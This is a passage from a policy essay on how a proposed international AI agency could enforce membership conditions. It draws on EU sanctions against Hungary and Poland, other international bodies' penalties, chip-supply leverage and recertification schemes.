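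Membership may even have helped such governments. In *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe*, Meyerrose (2024) discusses her research on how EU efforts to promote democracy may have had the opposite effect. One plausible reason is that ministers negotiate EU laws in Brussels, and national parliaments then have little say over those laws.

The EU's strongest penalty is in Article 7 of its founding treaty, which allows it to suspend a member's rights, including its vote. The procedure has three steps:

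1. Four-fifths of the other governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values, with the European Parliament's consent.
2. All the other governments can decide unanimously that a serious and persistent breach exists.
3. A qualified majority can then suspend some of the member's rights.

The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. The accused state has no vote, but Hungary and Poland could each block the second step for the other, and Orbán promised to do this for Poland. After Poland's government changed in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, offered Hungary similar protection. The governments held hearings on both countries but did not take even the first step, even though a single ally could not have blocked it. Many of them evidently did not want to condemn a member whose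 vote they might need.

### Withholding money

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. This requires only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Poland could not veto the regulation, so they held up the EU's seven-year budget until the other members agreed not to use the regulation before the EU's highest court had ruled on it. The court upheld it in February 2022.

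That December, the EU suspended about €6.3 billion in regional funds for Hungary, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). It also held back Hungary's share of the post-pandemic recovery fund until the country met 27 "super-milestones", mainly reforms to courts and anti-corruption bodies. The EU never used the 2020 regulation against Poland, but it withheld tens of billions of euros under the recovery fund's own rules. Its highest court also fined Poland up to €1 million a day for ignoring an order about the disciplinary body, and the Commission deducted more than €300 million from Poland's EU funds.

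The pressure produced some reform under Orbán. In 2023 Hungary strengthened its independent council of judges, and that December the Commission released €10.2 billion it had blocked under separate rules, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). But Hungary was then threatening to veto the start of Ukraine's membership talks and demanding the rest of its money. A day after the release, Orbán left the room so the other leaders could open the talks. The Commission said the court reforms had earned the payment. Even if that is true, a member with a veto can make others less willing to keep punishing it by threatening to block decisions they want.

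In both countries, the larger changes came after voters replaced the government. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023, and two months later the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion. It relied largely on a reform plan because Poland's president, an ally of the previous government, could still veto new laws. The Commission ended the Article 7 procedure in May 2024, but the president blocked important court reforms. Once the EU had begun paying out the money, it had less leverage over him.

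Hungary's new government had to make further changes before it could receive the frozen EU funds. Péter Magyar, who won the April 2026 election, had campaigned on recovering them. In May he agreed terms with the Commission for the release of €16.4 billion (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels*). Hungary had to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and give its own anti-corruption authority more power. The government says it amended more than 100 laws within months.

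In October the EU restored €4.2 billion of the regional funds. Hungary had already lost the other €2.1 billion for good, because suspended money lapses after about two years. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for a recovery payment of up to €10 billion, missing one on tax (*Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Sources told Euronews that the penalty for the missing condition would be "minimal" (*Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

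Changing the law is easier than making the changes work. Three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest in the autumn and agreed that Hungary's reforms largely met the conditions for releasing EU funds, but Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, adds that it remains to be seen whether the reforms work in practice. The Article 7 procedure against Hungary was still open in September, and a final decision was expected in early 2027, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

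The frozen EU money gave Magyar a good campaign promise, but Hungarians had many other reasons to vote against a government that had ruled for 16 years. Orbán gave up billions of euros rather than meet all the conditions. An AI agency should expect the same from a leader who sees a secret AI project as essential to staying in power.

### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 although their courts were still weak, and it kept them under special monitoring until September 2023. The Commission set six benchmarks for Bulgaria and four for Romania, on subjects such as judicial independence and high-level corruption, and reported regularly on their progress. For the first three years, the Commission could also have used safeguard clauses in the accession treaty, such as one that let other members refuse to recognise the two countries' court judgments, but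 it never did.

Romania made real progress for a while. Its anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against a former prime minister and many other politicians. But in 2017 a new government issued a decree that would have decriminalised some abuses of office, and withdrew it only after huge street protests. The following year the government dismissed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor. The Commission criticised these changes and added new recommendations, and later governments reversed some of the damage. Bulgaria went through the same monitoring and convicted far fewer senior politicians.

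*Monitoring, Money and Migrants* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches) found no systematic backsliding in the two countries' first years, and no significant difference between their paths and those of the 2004 entrants, which the EU did not monitor in this way. The monitoring may have helped two weaker countries keep pace, or it may have made little difference. Later events in Romania suggest that it worked best when prosecutors and protesters could use the reports against their own government, but it could not create such allies where they were missing.

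The reports gained some force because Bulgaria and Romania had not yet been admitted to the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. The Netherlands and other members cited corruption when they kept the two countries out, and both became full members only in January 2025. But the Commission had not made Schengen entry a formal reward for meeting the benchmarks, so neither government could be sure that reform would lead to entry.

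### What other organisations can withhold

At the WTO, a member can bring a case against another for breaking any binding promise, including those in an accession protocol like China's. If the loser does not comply, the winner may restrict trade with it by roughly the value of the harm. Retaliation works best for large economies. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. That was a small sum for the United States, which kept its restrictions. In an AI agency, a small country that caught a large one cheating would need other members to join it in imposing the penalty.

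The OECD can require reports after entry, as it did with Colombia on labour rights, but a government that doesn't mind criticism loses little by ignoring them.

Suspending a member's vote is a stronger signal, though it may not change the member's behavior much. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Syria admitted to the undeclared part of its chemical stockpile only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. The penalty can also drive a member away. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's vote. Russia stopped sending delegates and later stopped paying its dues. The assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019, while Russia still held Crimea.

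An organisation that pays in instalments can withhold money after each inspection. But the amount left shrinks with every payment, so a government can behave well until the last one. The recovery fund has this weakness because it closes at the end of 2026. If Hungary weakened its anti-corruption authority in 2028, the EU would need to find other money to withhold.

### Benefits that run out

AI may suit instalments better, because some of what an agency could offer never stops needing renewal:

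| Benefit | How quickly suppliers could withdraw it | What the state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model hosted abroad | Within hours | Work it has already done with the model |
| Confidential safety findings | Immediately, for new ones | Everything it has already read |
| Advanced chips | From the next delivery | Installed chips, for several years |
| Chip-making machines | Slowly, by refusing parts and repairs | The factory and its engineers' skills |
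| A copy of a model | Never | The model |

Chips are the most useful of these for keeping a hold on members, because they wear out and because the frontier moves. Suppose a country loses 20% of its chips each year after a cut-off, while the largest training runs elsewhere keep growing fourfold a year:

yearly change relative to the frontier = 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2

A country that could train a model a tenth the size of the largest ones would, after two years, be able to train one only a 250th of their size. Losing chips this way would be a heavy penalty for a government that wants to compete, but it would do less for safety because better training methods can more than make up for the loss.

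A government planning to break the rules could buy extra chips first. The agency could watch the register for unusual purchases and ask suppliers to deliver only what a member can install within the next few months. Suppliers would also lose sales during a suspension, so some would press for it to end early.

The agency should wait longest to hand over things it cannot take back. For example, a country might use a hosted model for its first five years of membership before the agency considers giving it a copy. A chip factory is a borderline case because its most advanced machines need regular servicing by the manufacturer, but a country could run older machines for years and train people to repair them.

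Hosted models could also lose their value as leverage. If a member can download a free model that is nearly as good as the best hosted one, it loses little when its access is cut off.

### Permanent membership or recertification?

If membership is permanent, a violator keeps its benefits until other states agree to punish it. An agency could instead make approval expire, so that a member keeps its benefits only if it passes another review. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could work this way. A violator's allies could no longer protect it just by blocking a vote. But if renewal needed a vote, a rival could delay the renewal of a member that had done nothing wrong, as EU members have delayed the accession of candidates. Inspectors should therefore decide on renewal, as they would on admission.

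Expiry dates can be postponed too. In 2021 the EU approved Britain's data protection law for four years, which let companies keep sending personal data there. Britain was changing the law when the approval was due to expire, and the EU extended it by six months because stopping the transfers would have disrupted thousands of businesses. An AI agency might face the same choice if a member's approval was about to expire before a late review was finished, and the lapse would harm the country's hospitals. The agency should allow one short extension if its own inspectors are late, but none if the member has refused to let them in.

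To keep the work manageable, the agency could again reserve full reviews for countries with large clusters or frontier developers.

The greatest danger is that a state will also stop admitting inspectors when it loses its benefits. In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, so the inspectors knew less about the country that worried them most. So only the benefits should expire, and the duty to admit inspectors should continue.

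A legal duty may not be enough to make a state keep admitting inspectors, so the state also needs benefits that it would lose by expelling them. Suppose membership brings benefits worth 10, and a government would gain 5 by expelling the inspectors. If the agency withdraws all the benefits over a weak testing law, the government has nothing more to lose and still gains 5 by expelling them. If the agency withdraws only 4, the government would lose the remaining 6, which is more than it would gain, so it has reason to let the inspectors stay. The agency could, for example, first stop deliveries of new chips and keep hosted models available for as long as inspectors had access.

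Some members will fail a review without having done anything wrong, because entry tests for AI go out of date quickly. Suppose a country joins with a law that requires safety tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As training becomes more efficient, developers could soon build equally capable models below that threshold. The law would then miss models it was meant to cover, even though the government had not weakened it.

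A member whose AI law has gone out of date could get six months to update it, with help if needed and no loss of benefits. A member that backslides, by repealing its law or dismissing its inspectors, should lose some benefits at once. Reviewers could tell which case applies by comparing the member's current laws and staffing with the baseline the agency recorded before it joined.

Founding members should face the same reviews as later members. Otherwise, a state that joined in the first year could keep a law that would be too weak for admission in the fifth.
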